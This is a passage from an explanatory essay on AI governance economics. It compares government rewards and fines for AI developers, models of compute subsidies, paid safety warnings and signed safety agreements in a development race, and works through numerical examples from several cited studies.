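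The external-loss calculation can include benefits to other people as well as harm. Suppose that safe development brings other people a benefit of G for every 1 that it brings the developers, and that unsafe development brings these benefits s times as fast unless there is a disaster. The innovation zone then ends at

p_r = (s − 1)/(s + E/(1 + G)).

With s = 1.5 and both E and G equal to 10, the boundary is 21%, compared with 4.3% when other people get no benefit. The case for restraint therefore depends on how the harm from a disaster compares with the technology's total benefits. A vaccine developed during a deadly epidemic could justify more risk than a product whose benefits go mostly to its maker.

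A calculation like this can still favor a risk that most people would refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations, people's actual preferences and the consent of those put at risk. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence.

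*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are now alive. In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom calls this one possible part of a broader moral view, not a position to endorse all things considered. If future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

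## When a reward and a fine of equal size differ

Rewards had little effect in Han and colleagues' simulations partly because developers had to slow their own work to reward each other, and few kept doing so. A government can instead pay for rewards out of taxes, so they can be as strong as any fine.

Suppose a developer would earn 50 by working safely and 57 by working unsafely. If the government pays 10 for safe work, the developer compares 60 with 57. If it instead fines the developer 10 for unsafe work, the developer compares 50 with 47. Either way, working safely earns 3 more. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) start from this equivalence in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, a survey of the economics of both incentives, and then ask when it does not hold.

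The equivalence also holds in the race model, where developers copy one another based on the difference between their payoffs. Paying every safe developer 10 changes that difference by the same amount as fining every unsafe developer 10.

A large government reward can therefore cause over-regulation too. With the same prize and speed advantage as before and a disaster probability of 0.1, safety becomes risk-dominant if safe developers receive a little more than 77 per round, or if unsafe ones lose that much. Either policy would replace unsafe pairs, who earn about 69 each, with safe pairs, who earn 51 each from the race itself. Rewards do no harm at low risk if they are small or short-lived, but nothing limits a generous government's rewards in this way.

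This harm would be easy to overlook. A reward of 80 per round for each safe developer raises the developers' average payoff from 69 to 131, but taxpayers supply 80 of that. A fine of 80 that nobody ends up paying lowers the average to 51. Both policies waste 18 per developer per round, but under the reward the waste is visible only after subtracting the taxpayers' money.

A reward and a sanction that change speed by the same amount can produce the same winner but different finishing times. If a government added 0.6 to the speed of safe developers, a safe developer would win at a speed of 1.6 against 1.5 and finish after about 63 rounds. If the government instead took 0.6 from the speed of unsafe developers, the safe developer would win at 1 against 0.9 and finish after 100 rounds. Anyone who values an early finish would prefer the reward, if public help can speed up careful work that much.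 Payments and fines don't change speeds, so they differ for other reasons.

### Who pays, and how often

A government has to pay a reward to everyone who complies, but it collects a fine only from those who don't, so it rarely has to collect a fine that works. If an incentive of 10 persuades 90 out of 100 developers to work safely, the government pays 900 in rewards or collects 100 in fines. If only 20 comply, the government pays 200 or collects 800. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest credit the economist Donald Wittman with the rule that, when a reward and a fine cost the same to administer per payment, rewards are better if fewer than half will comply and fines are better otherwise.

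Some reward money is wasted on people who would have complied anyway. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, describe a Mexican program that paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners between 2009 and 2012. Economists who studied it estimated that about half of the participants would have bought efficient models without the money. In a technology race, this waste would be greatest in the compliance zone, where developers move towards safety on their own. At a disaster probability of 0.9, a government that offered each developer 80 per round for safety would pay nearly all of them and change almost nobody's conduct. An unnecessary fine at the same level of risk costs very little, since there is hardly anyone to fine.

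A government can also use fines to deter more developers than it could punish. For example, a regulator that has the resources for only one prosecution could list ten developers and announce that it will prosecute the first one on the list who skips precautions. The first developer complies to avoid prosecution, so the regulator can still threaten the second, who also complies, and so on down the list. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, point out that rewards cannot do this, because the government must pay a reward to each developer who complies.

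This method works only if developers know the order in which they would be fined and cannot all agree to skip precautions at once, which a few large firms might be able to do. It also lets a government with few resources coerce many people, and Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest consider the resulting risk of abuse a drawback of fines.

Governments use rewards surprisingly often, given how much favors fines. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci observe in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that modern legal systems increasingly use rewards. Part of their explanation is that lawmakers often don't know what they can reasonably ask of each person.

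Suppose precautions would prevent harm worth 100, and they cost one developer 90 and another 110. Only the first developer's precautions are worth their cost. A reward of 100 and a fine of 100 both lead the first developer to take precautions and the second to skip them. But under the fine, the second developer loses 100 for making the efficient choice, while under the reward nobody ends up worse off than before. If the government knew each developer's costs, it could exempt the second from the fine, but it usually doesn't know them.

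This is a better argument for using rewards when a regulator lacks information than the innovation zone argument, because it also applies when the risk is high. When a technology is new, a regulator may not know which precautions are feasible, or for whom, and a fine would fall on developers who had no reasonable way to comply. The argument weakens as the industry settles on standard practices. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks that a developer who does 100 worth of harm to others should pay 100, whatever its precautions would have cost.

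### Firms that enter, leave or can't pay

Rewards raise profits for firms that qualify, and fines lower them for firms that don't, so over time both can change the number of firms in an industry. One objection to paying polluters to stop is that each firm may pollute less while the industry as a whole pollutes more, because the payments keep more firms in business. The usual reference for this objection is *Taxes versus subsidies*, a textbook chapter by Baumol and Oates republished online in 2012.

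Suppose ten firms each do 10 units of harm, and precautions cut this to 6 per firm. If a fine makes the firms take precautions and drives two out of business, total harm falls from 100 to 48. If a reward makes them take precautions but attracts eight new firms, total harm rises to 108.

Fullerton and Mohr suggest combining the subsidy with a tax on output. In one of their models, the combination improved welfare more than three times as much as the subsidy alone. A government could treat developers similarly by charging each one a fee of 10 to take part and paying 10 back to those who work safely. Safe developers would then break even and unsafe ones would lose 10, as with a fine of 10.

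In the race model, safe developers do no harm however many there are, but new entrants make the prize harder to win safely. At a disaster probability of 0.6, the reward needed to make safety risk-dominant rises from about 20 per round with two developers to about 26 with three. If a government bases its reward on the number of firms already in the race, the reward may attract another firm and then be too small.

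Strict rules and fines can have the opposite of their intended effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, all of which can pay for extra safety training. In this analysis, a minimum safety standard never reduces the total amount of training, and a demanding one increases it. But the training costs money, so if the standard is too strict, the supplier may leave the market or the firms may decide not to use the language model.

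Tsoy also finds that subsidizing a model's supplier does not increase total safety training if the firms using the model respond by adding less of their own. Suppose that the firms want the equivalent of 100 units of safety training in the model. If the supplier provides 60, they add 40. If the government then pays the supplier to provide 80, the firms add only 20, and the total is still 100. Subsidizing the firms would raise the total, because they would want more than 100 units if training were cheaper. Subsidizing the supplier helps only when the supplier already provides so much that the firms add nothing.

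Fines for accidents also increase safety training in Tsoy's model. They reduce profits at no cost to the government, whereas subsidies raise profits at public expense. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so these results apply to problems like a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. If a technology could cause a disaster, driving a supplier out of the market might be better.

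A fine also has to be one the firm can pay. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping precautions and regulators catch one unsafe developer in five. The fine must exceed $50 million to make skipping them unprofitable. But if the developer has only $30 million, the most it can expect to lose is a fifth of that, or $6 million, so it still skips them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term from Steven Shavell.

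Rewards depend on the government's wealth instead of the developer's. In this example, the government could inspect one developer in five and pay a little over $50 million to each one it found safe, or it could combine a $30 million fine with a reward of just over $20 million. Developers' inability to pay large fines is the biggest problem when small developers are chasing a large prize, since they have little to lose. In the race model, it also rules out fining a developer after a disaster, because the developer has already lost everything it gained. A regulator can avoid the problem by slowing developers down instead, which works even on a firm that has no money.

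### Baselines and politics

To reward developers for becoming safer, a government has to decide what to compare them with. If it compares them with their own past conduct, they have a reason to start out badly. If a developer has four unsafe projects and receives 10 for each one it makes safe, it could announce a fifth that it never meant to pursue and collect another 10. It would gain nothing by announcing the fifth if the government instead charged 10 for each unsafe project. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but the government then has to pay every developer that already meets it.

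Fines need a baseline as well. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest mention the economist Edward Lazear's suggestion, made about workers' pay, that penalties should be used if the best possible performance is easier to define, and bonuses if the worst is easier to define. For a new technology, a complete lack of precautions is much easier to define than perfect safety, so this suggestion favors rewards.

Governments also tend to pay for what they can count, which may not be what they want. In the Mexican program, households that replaced a refrigerator used about 8% less electricity. Those that replaced an air conditioner used more, because the new ones were cheaper to run and people left them on longer. A government that paid developers for each safety engineer they hired could likewise fail to get safer technology.

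Rewards are easier to get through a legislature than fines. A fine takes money from a small, well-organized group and spreads the benefit thinly over everyone else, so the group has far more reason to fight the fine than anyone else has to defend it. A reward pays that group and spreads the cost thinly, so it meets less opposition. Galle (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, concludes that governments use too many rewards for this reason, and that penalties are usually better for discouraging harmful conduct.

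Some environmental scholars reply that a second-best policy is worth adopting if a better one can't pass. Galle compares this to giving in to blackmail, because an industry that learns it can get paid for being dangerous and obstructive has a reason to be more so next time. This objection is serious when the same firms will compete again over the next technology, but weaker when the race happens only once.

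Driesen and Popp are more sympathetic to rewards. Their main example is the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which set aside an estimated $370 billion in climate subsidies and put no general price on carbon. They argue that a country that taxes carbon tempts others to undercut it, while a country that subsidizes clean industry pushes others to match its subsidies. The same reasoning could apply to countries racing to develop a technology, because fining domestic developers puts them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, while paying for their precautions does not.

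Supporters of the act also expected it to last. Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks* (2024) argued that subsidies are harder to repeal than regulations because subsidies help build industries that then defend them. But Congress cut short many of the act's tax credits in July 2025. One case doesn't settle whether rewards usually outlast rules, but a developer deciding whether to spend years on precautions would be unwise to count on the payments continuing.

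### Mistakes in telling safe from unsafe

A government can't reward or fine anyone until somebody has worked out who is safe, and inspectors make mistakes. Suppose that they miss 20% of unsafe developers and falsely accuse 10% of safe ones. With a reward of 10, a safe developer receives 9 on average and an unsafe one receives 2. With a fine of 10, a safe developer loses 1 on average and an unsafe one loses 8. The gap is 7 in both cases. In general, it is

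size of the incentive × (1 − share of violations missed − share of safe developers falsely accused),

so both kinds of mistake weaken rewards and fines equally. If inspectors check only one developer in five, the gap shrinks to a fifth of this for either incentive. Firms that dislike risk will then respond more strongly to a fine, because they can avoid the gamble by complying, whereas with a reward it is the compliant firms who have to gamble on getting paid.

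Inspection mistakes have different effects under a fine and a reward. A safe developer wrongly judged unsafe loses money under a fine but only misses a payment under a reward. An unsafe developer that inspectors fail to catch pays nothing under a fine but receives a payment under a reward.

This matters when firms can choose whether to take part at all. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, give an example in which inspectors judge correctly three times out of four, precautions cost each firm somewhere between 0 and 1, and the activity is worth 1.5 to some firms and 0.5 to others. With 20 firms of the first kind and 80 of the second, their assumptions give:

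| Policy | Safe firms | Unsafe firms | Firms that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fine of 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Fine of 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Reward of 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling the fine makes the last ten unsafe firms take precautions, but it also drives away 20 firms that were already taking them. The activity is worth little to those 20 firms, so they would rather give it up than risk being wrongly charged the larger fine. The reward drives no firms away and produces the most safe firms, but it leaves 50 unsafe ones, each with a one in four chance of receiving the reward anyway.

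The best of these outcomes depends on the activity. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov give housing discrimination as one example, where society loses if fair landlords leave the market because they fear a wrongful penalty. In a race for a single prize, the larger fine looks best. One unsafe developer can beat any number of safe ones, so the number of unsafe developers matters more than the number of safe ones.

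The freedom to stay out probably also explains the results in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025). The paper models pairs of firms that do best by adopting different technologies and can agree beforehand to do so. An outside institution then either rewards firms that keep the agreement or punishes those that break it, with incentives of the same size. When the institution did nothing else, rewards produced more coordination at every budget that Ogbo and colleagues tried. Rewards encourage firms to sign an agreement, whereas punishments discourage them from signing.

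Punishment sometimes did better than reward when the institution also spent part of its budget paying firms to sign. In one version of the game, punishment's largest lead was about 7.5 percentage points, when around 30% of the budget went to these payments. In another version, where the two technologies were closer in value, rewards led by as much as 31 points. Ogbo and colleagues compare incentives of equal size without matching the total cost of the policies. An institution that rewards everyone who keeps an agreement will usually spend more than one that punishes the few who break it. Their model covers the choice of technologies and includes no safety risk.

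Developers also influence what inspectors see. They have a reason to show safety work that could earn a reward, but to hide lapses that could bring a fine. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that this makes rewards useful when inspectors depend on the developer's cooperation.

Sometimes, though, the evidence can only prove that a developer broke the rules, as when a leaked message shows that it skipped its tests. An ordinary reward for proven safety won't work in this case, because no message could prove that a developer never skipped a test. The government could instead pay every developer and take the money back from those it catches. This is effectively a fine that the government has funded in advance, and it is expensive. If inspectors check 10% of developers and 20% of all developers are unsafe, an ordinary reward goes to the 8% found safe, while 98% keep the advance payment.

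### How to pay the inspectors

Bova and colleagues recommend a similar payment, but for inspectors rather than developers. In their model, the government requires every developer to submit to a private regulator. A thorough regulator spends 1 more than a lax one and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while a lax one catches none. Developers can see which kind they have before deciding whether to take precautions. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to about half the speed of a safe one.

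The government can't directly see which regulators are thorough. It could pay a bounty, which regulators receive only for the violations they catch. It could also offer what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, which regulators always receive unless they let an unsafe developer through. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn on average:

| How developers behave | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
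|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because a thorough regulator can influence only developers who behave differently when watched. It deters these developers so well that it finds no violations. If it depends on bounties, it therefore earns nothing and loses the 1 it spent on being thorough. Lax regulators do better, so other regulators copy them, and developers in the dilemma zone remain as unsafe as they would be without regulators.

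The bounty fails because governments rarely collect a fine that deters violations. This suits a government that wants safe developers, but it leaves an inspector who is paid from violations with little income. Bova and colleagues add that such an inspector would also be tempted to exaggerate or invent violations. With the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because it missed nothing, while a lax regulator loses its payment when the government discovers what it missed.

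The payment also has to be more than 1, the extra cost of being thorough. If lax regulators happened to catch half of all unsafe developers, it would have to be more than 1.33, since they would sometimes keep the payment by luck. A payment above about 2.8 can be too large, because thorough regulators then make a profit even when every developer stays unsafe. This gives them a reason to go on catching and slowing developers even in the innovation zone. If a disaster would do enough harm to people outside the race, Bova and colleagues no longer consider this a serious drawback and think larger payments are justified.

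Even a payment of the right size doesn't keep all regulators thorough. If developers come to act safely whoever inspects them, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2 (top row of the table). Regulators then become lax, and unsafe development can return, much as it does after ordinary safe developers have replaced sanctioners.

The most demanding assumption is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed a violation. If it discovered only one missed violation in ten, a lax regulator would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to be more than 10, rather than more than 1, to make thoroughness worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs to monitor developers well itself. It can do so later than the regulators, and perhaps less often, but it still has to discover the missed violations before somebody wins the race.

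## Rewards that make a disaster more likely

The case for using rewards when the risk is unknown rests on the assumption that a reward can at worst be wasted. This is true in Han and colleagues' model because a safe developer runs no risk, no matter how fast it moves.

Suppose instead that two developers who reward each other each faced a 20% probability of disaster because they move at a speed of 2.5. They would earn about 101 per round instead of 126, still nearly twice the 51 that ordinary safe developers earn. The reward would be a success by the model's measure, even though it introduced disasters where there were none before.

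In other models, speed itself is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's race against safety research, for example, help that speeds up the leader can add to the danger, however careful that firm is. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study, from the government's perspective, what happens to safety when developers are given cheaper computing power to use as they like.

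### Cheaper computing power for everyone

Each developer in this model buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. If it spends X_P on performance and X_S on safety, it produces

P = B × X_P^β and S = A × X_S^α × P^(−θ).

These letters are unrelated to the ones in the race model. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing power used for them. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. S is the odds against causing a disaster, so an S of 19 means 19 to 1, or a 5% chance of disaster.

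A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of the developers' total performance, so a weaker developer still has some chance. A disaster cancels the prize and causes every developer the same loss, whoever caused it. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, while in a second version only the winner can.

Now suppose that computing power becomes cheaper and each developer doubles both X_P and X_S. Performance grows by a factor of 2^β. Safety grows by 2^α because of the extra safety work, but shrinks by 2^(θβ) because the system is more capable. The net effect is to multiply S by 2^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 if

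θ > α/β.

With α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. At θ = 2, doubling the computing power used for both performance and safety turns a 5% chance of disaster into 6.9%. Developers can respond by moving some computing power from performance to safety, but Jensen and colleagues find that identical developers never move enough to reverse the result. Cheaper computing power lowers safety when θ is above α/β and raises it when θ is below. These and their other results are regularities they found by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and have not been proven as theorems.

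Nobody has a good estimate of θ. It could be low or even negative where customers insist on safety, as they might with driverless cars. Jensen and colleagues think a significant conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely.

### A modest subsidy and a very large one

A government could also make computing power cheaper for only one developer. The effect depends on the size of the discount. The illustrative figures below are calculated from Jensen and colleagues' equations, with α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2. There are two developers, and each starts with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, each developer loses as much as the prize is worth.

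| Discount for one developer | Its chance of winning | Its chance of causing a disaster | Rival's chance of causing one | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 45% | 55% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 71% | 60% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 94% | 70% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 99.3% | 80% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 8.1% |

With a discount of 71%, the developer uses four times as much computing power for safety as before and 2.2 times as much for performance. Its chance of causing a disaster still rises, because quadrupling the computing power used for safety only doubles the effect of that work, and the gain in performance more than offsets this.

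A very large discount works differently. Once the developer has an 80% chance of winning, more performance can't improve its position much, but a disaster would take away a prize it will probably get. It therefore spends about 150 times as much on safety as it did at the start, and only 10 times as much on performance. The rival has little hope of winning, so it spends less on performance. As the discount approaches 100%, the chance of disaster approaches zero.

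In this example, though, a 94% discount only returns the risk to its original level. A government that offered a larger discount would in effect be choosing the winner. The result also assumes that performance matters only for winning. If a better system is worth more in itself, the favored developer has a reason to keep improving it even without a serious rival, and Jensen and colleagues note that the result may then not hold.

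### Helping the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are only somewhat different, a government that can't afford to end the competition often makes a disaster more likely by helping the more careful one.

A careful developer can be defined as one who thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidizing the careful developer is better, because the rival would spend very little on safety if it won. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, giving the same subsidy to the less careful one can be safer. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the careful one isn't necessarily better, even when their beliefs are very far apart.

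The case for helping the careful developer is even weaker if "careful" means expecting to lose more in a disaster. In one example, any developer can cause a disaster, the careful developer expects to lose twice as much from one as its rival expects to, and the subsidy halves the price of computing power. Helping the less careful developer is then safer at every value of θ shown.

Rewarding the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely because the two developers react differently to falling behind. If the government helps the careful one, the other cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to compensate. If it helps the less careful one, that developer gets a lead and can slow down, while the careful developer gives up less safety to catch up than its rival would. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that cares only about safety and not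 about winning.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which gives some support to the first half of this mechanism. The experiment didn't include subsidies, so it doesn't show how much a rival's reward would add to this tendency.

Similar problems arise when one developer is better at improving performance. If θ is low, both are willing to work on safety, and subsidizing the stronger one can push the weaker one into skimping on safety. If θ is fairly high, subsidizing the stronger one is better because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. At still higher values in Jensen and colleagues' example, the safest policy is to subsidize neither.

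To tell whether such a subsidy will help, a government therefore needs to know how strongly safety conflicts with performance, who can cause a disaster, and how different the developers are. This weakens the policy's main attraction, which is that it suits governments that know little. The problem doesn't arise in the 2021 model, which assumes that a rewarded developer stays perfectly safe and that an unsafe rival has no precautions left to drop.

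### Paying laboratories to publish warnings

The subsidies that Jensen and colleagues study go to developers regardless of how they use the money. A government could instead pay for a specific safe act, such as publishing a warning about a dangerous capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) explains how such payments can also raise the risk of disaster, even if every warning is true.

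In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof that its technology can do something dangerous and decides whether to publish it. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely.

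In the worked example, 70% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced. Speeding up lowers the rival's payoff by 6, partly because of the extra danger that the warning has confirmed. It also adds 10, but only if the laboratory is advanced, so the rival wants to speed up only if it thinks the chance of that is at least 60%. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, so advanced laboratories have more reason to keep quiet.

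Publishing also reduces a laboratory's payoff by an amount between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. Suppose a warning is worth v to the laboratory, including any subsidy, and the rival speeds up after a share x of warnings. An advanced laboratory then publishes with probability (v − 3x)/12, and a less advanced one with probability (v − x)/12.

If the rival never reacted, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and it would want to react. With a modest v, if it always reacted, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that reacting would no longer pay. The rival ends up speeding up after some warnings, just often enough to keep the advanced share at 60%:

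0.7(v − 3x) / [0.7(v − 3x) + 0.3(v − x)] = 0.6, which gives x = v/6.6.

When v is 4, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Suppose a larger subsidy raises v to 5. If the rival didn't change its behavior, more of the advanced laboratories would publish, and their share of warnings would rise to 63%. That makes speeding up worthwhile, so the rival does it more often, until enough advanced laboratories stop publishing to bring their share back to 60%, which happens when the rival speeds up after 76% of warnings. Both kinds of laboratory still publish more than they did when v was 4, so the subsidy leads to more warnings, and the rival speeds up after a larger share of them.

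An auditor might miss this, because the published warnings would all be true and would come from the same mix of laboratories as before.

In the example, each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points through the defenders' work, but raises it by 4 points if the rival speeds up. The results for different subsidies are:

| Subsidy per warning | Projects that lead to a warning | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
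|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 5.3% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

These changes are small next to the 3.6% risk of an accident without any warnings, mainly because few projects lead to one. They show why the best subsidy is positive but limited. Up to 1.725, increasing the subsidy does more good through extra warnings than harm through additional acceleration. Further increases do more harm than good, and beyond 4.2 the subsidized warnings are worse than no warnings.

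Let m be the reduction in risk from the defenders' work (0.03), a the increase from acceleration (0.04), L the laboratory's own loss in an accident (25), and R the value of v at which the rival starts to react to every warning (6.6). The subsidy that minimizes risk is

m × (R/(2a) − L), or zero if this is negative.

The best subsidy is positive only if the laboratory's own stake in avoiding an accident is small enough. A laboratory with little to lose publishes too few warnings because it ignores the benefit to everyone else, but one with a lot to lose already publishes enough, and paying it to publish more only provokes the rival. With the example's other values unchanged, the best subsidy falls to zero when L reaches 140. The cap matters only if acceleration adds more risk than the defenders remove. Otherwise, every warning lowers the risk on balance.

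In this model, a laboratory that receives no subsidy publishes a warning only if it expects the warning to make an accident less likely, because it bears the cost of publishing and suffers from the rival's reaction. A subsidy may lead it to publish even when the warning makes an accident more likely. But without any subsidy, every laboratory might keep quiet, fearing that the rival would treat a warning as certain proof of a lead. In the example, any subsidy above 0.25 rules this out.

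Ding suggests also paying for confidential warnings, which reach defenders but not the rival. Suppose that these lower the risk by 2 points instead of 3, because fewer defenders receive them. An advanced laboratory then gives up 0.25 by warning confidentially, so it would stop warning publicly if the rival reacted to more than about 8% of public warnings. The rival then reacts to about 8% of them instead of 61%, and with a subsidy of 3.25 the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Raising both subsidies equally no longer makes the rival react more often, because it doesn't change what a laboratory gives up by warning confidentially.

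It is hard to tell how strongly real rivals react to warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity program a week later, but Ding says public records can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's reaction was clearer in a case that involved no safety warning. It reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A lead that looks impossible to close may instead discourage rivals from speeding up.

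### Whether a reward can turn into speed

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the reward can speed up the developer who receives it, while in Ding's it speeds up a rival. A government choosing a reward therefore has to consider whom it will speed up. A reward of extra speed, as in the 2021 model, has the most direct effect. Computing power and money are nearly as easy to turn into speed, because a developer can use them for almost anything. Public recognition gives a developer no resources to divert, but it can alert rivals to the developer's lead. A shared testing method is probably harder to misuse than any of these.

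Computing power labeled as safety funding can still help a laboratory make its models more capable. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". The company estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, using best-effort labels for a single week. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 units of computing power for safety and a government gives it another 6 for safety. The laboratory could move its own 6 units to making its models more capable and still appear to use as much for safety as before.

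There is still a good reason to pay for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers probably do too little exploratory safety work, because each pays the full cost up front while others share the benefits. It therefore describes public grants as essential.

Supporters of rewards can reply that the government should pay only for verified safety work. In the earlier illustration, a 71% discount on all of one developer's computing power raised the chance of a disaster from 9.8% to 10.3%. If the same discount applied only to computing power used for safety, the chance would fall to 8.8%. The developer would still buy about 30% more computing power for performance, at full price, because better safety work makes it less risky to go faster.

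Verified safety work can also directly make a technology more capable. In one of Gan's scenarios, a unit of computing power spent on safety advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. If a laboratory raises its safety share from 5% to 14.5% by taking computing power from its customers, capability research goes about 2% faster. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without this side effect, so a spillover of this size would be a poor reason not to fund safety research.

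The bigger limitation is that competitors can still race. Gan found that requiring more safety work therefore helps much less than limiting speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Verification would require access that outsiders have rarely had. An auditor would need to see how a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety, and judge whether the safety work also speeds up capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how laboratories allocate computing power. The company also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

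Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such a contract would also deal with the indirect diversion, because a developer that used its safety gains to go faster would fall below the promised level and lose the discount. But the government would have to measure how safe the technology is, which is harder than measuring how much computing power went into making it safe.

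## Sanctions only for developers who promised to be safe

A contract that offers developers something in return for safety binds only those who sign it. In a 2022 journal article that follows up their 2021 paper, Han and colleagues use this feature to deal with unknown risk. Before a race, two developers can agree to take precautions in every round. A developer who signs and then skips the precautions faces a sanction, but one who never signed can develop unsafely without being sanctioned.

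The proposal goes beyond the advice to start with rewards. Han writes in an overview of the group's work that neither simple sanctions nor simple rewards can fully solve the problem while there is little data on the risk.

The agreement takes effect only if both developers sign. Han and colleagues compare five strategies:

| Developer | Signs? | If both have signed | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
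| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and sanctions an unsafe rival | Unsafe |
| Plain signatory | Yes | Safe, but never sanctions | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Honest risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe refuser | No | – | Safe |

### Who beats whom

With a speed advantage of 1.5, a disaster probability of 0.6, and a sanction that takes 1 off the cheat's speed and 0.3 off the enforcer's, each developer on the left earns about this much per round:

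| | Enforcer | Plain signatory | Cheat | Honest risk-taker | Safe refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 51 | 51 | 71.5 | 31 | 61 |
| Plain signatory | 51 | 51 | 0.6 | 31 | 61 |
| Cheat | under 2 | 61 | 31 | 31 | 61 |
| Honest risk-taker | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 61 |
| Safe refuser | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 51 |

An enforcer never earns less than an honest risk-taker. Against a rival that refuses to sign, both are unsafe and earn the same. Against an enforcer, another enforcer earns 51 and a risk-taker earns 31. A lone enforcer among risk-takers therefore earns as much as they do, and it earns more once a second enforcer appears. Ordinary safe developers have a much harder start because they lose to unsafe ones.

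At a disaster probability of 0.1, an honest risk-taker earns 69 against an enforcer, while two enforcers still earn only 51 each against one another. Refusing to sign now gives the higher payoff, so risk-takers spread. Under a blanket sanction, the enforcer would have slowed the risk-taker down and won the prize.

Signing beats refusing whenever a safe pair earns more than an unsafe pair, which is true when

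p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is exactly the top of the innovation zone. Self-interested developers therefore sign when signing is better for the group and refuse when it isn't, as long as cheats don't undermine the agreement.

Enforcers easily keep cheats out when sanctioning barely slows the enforcers themselves. When it slows both developers by 1, however, a cheat still wins the race, though slowly, and at a disaster probability of 0.6 it earns about 22 against an enforcer, who earns about −1. Enforcers earn 51 from one another, so a lone cheat can't profitably join them, but a lone enforcer does badly among cheats. But cheats and honest risk-takers earn the same from each other, so a population of cheats can drift into one of risk-takers, where enforcers can grow.

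Plain signatories weaken the agreement the same way ordinary safe developers weaken blanket sanctions. They can replace enforcers by chance, and cheats then take over.

### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who follow payoffs closely (β = 1). Honest risk-takers prevailed in the innovation zone and enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, whether sanctioning reduced the enforcer's payoff by 0.3 or 1. The smaller reduction gave better results in the dilemma zone, while the larger one left some cheats. The general pattern held when they set β to 0.1 or 10.

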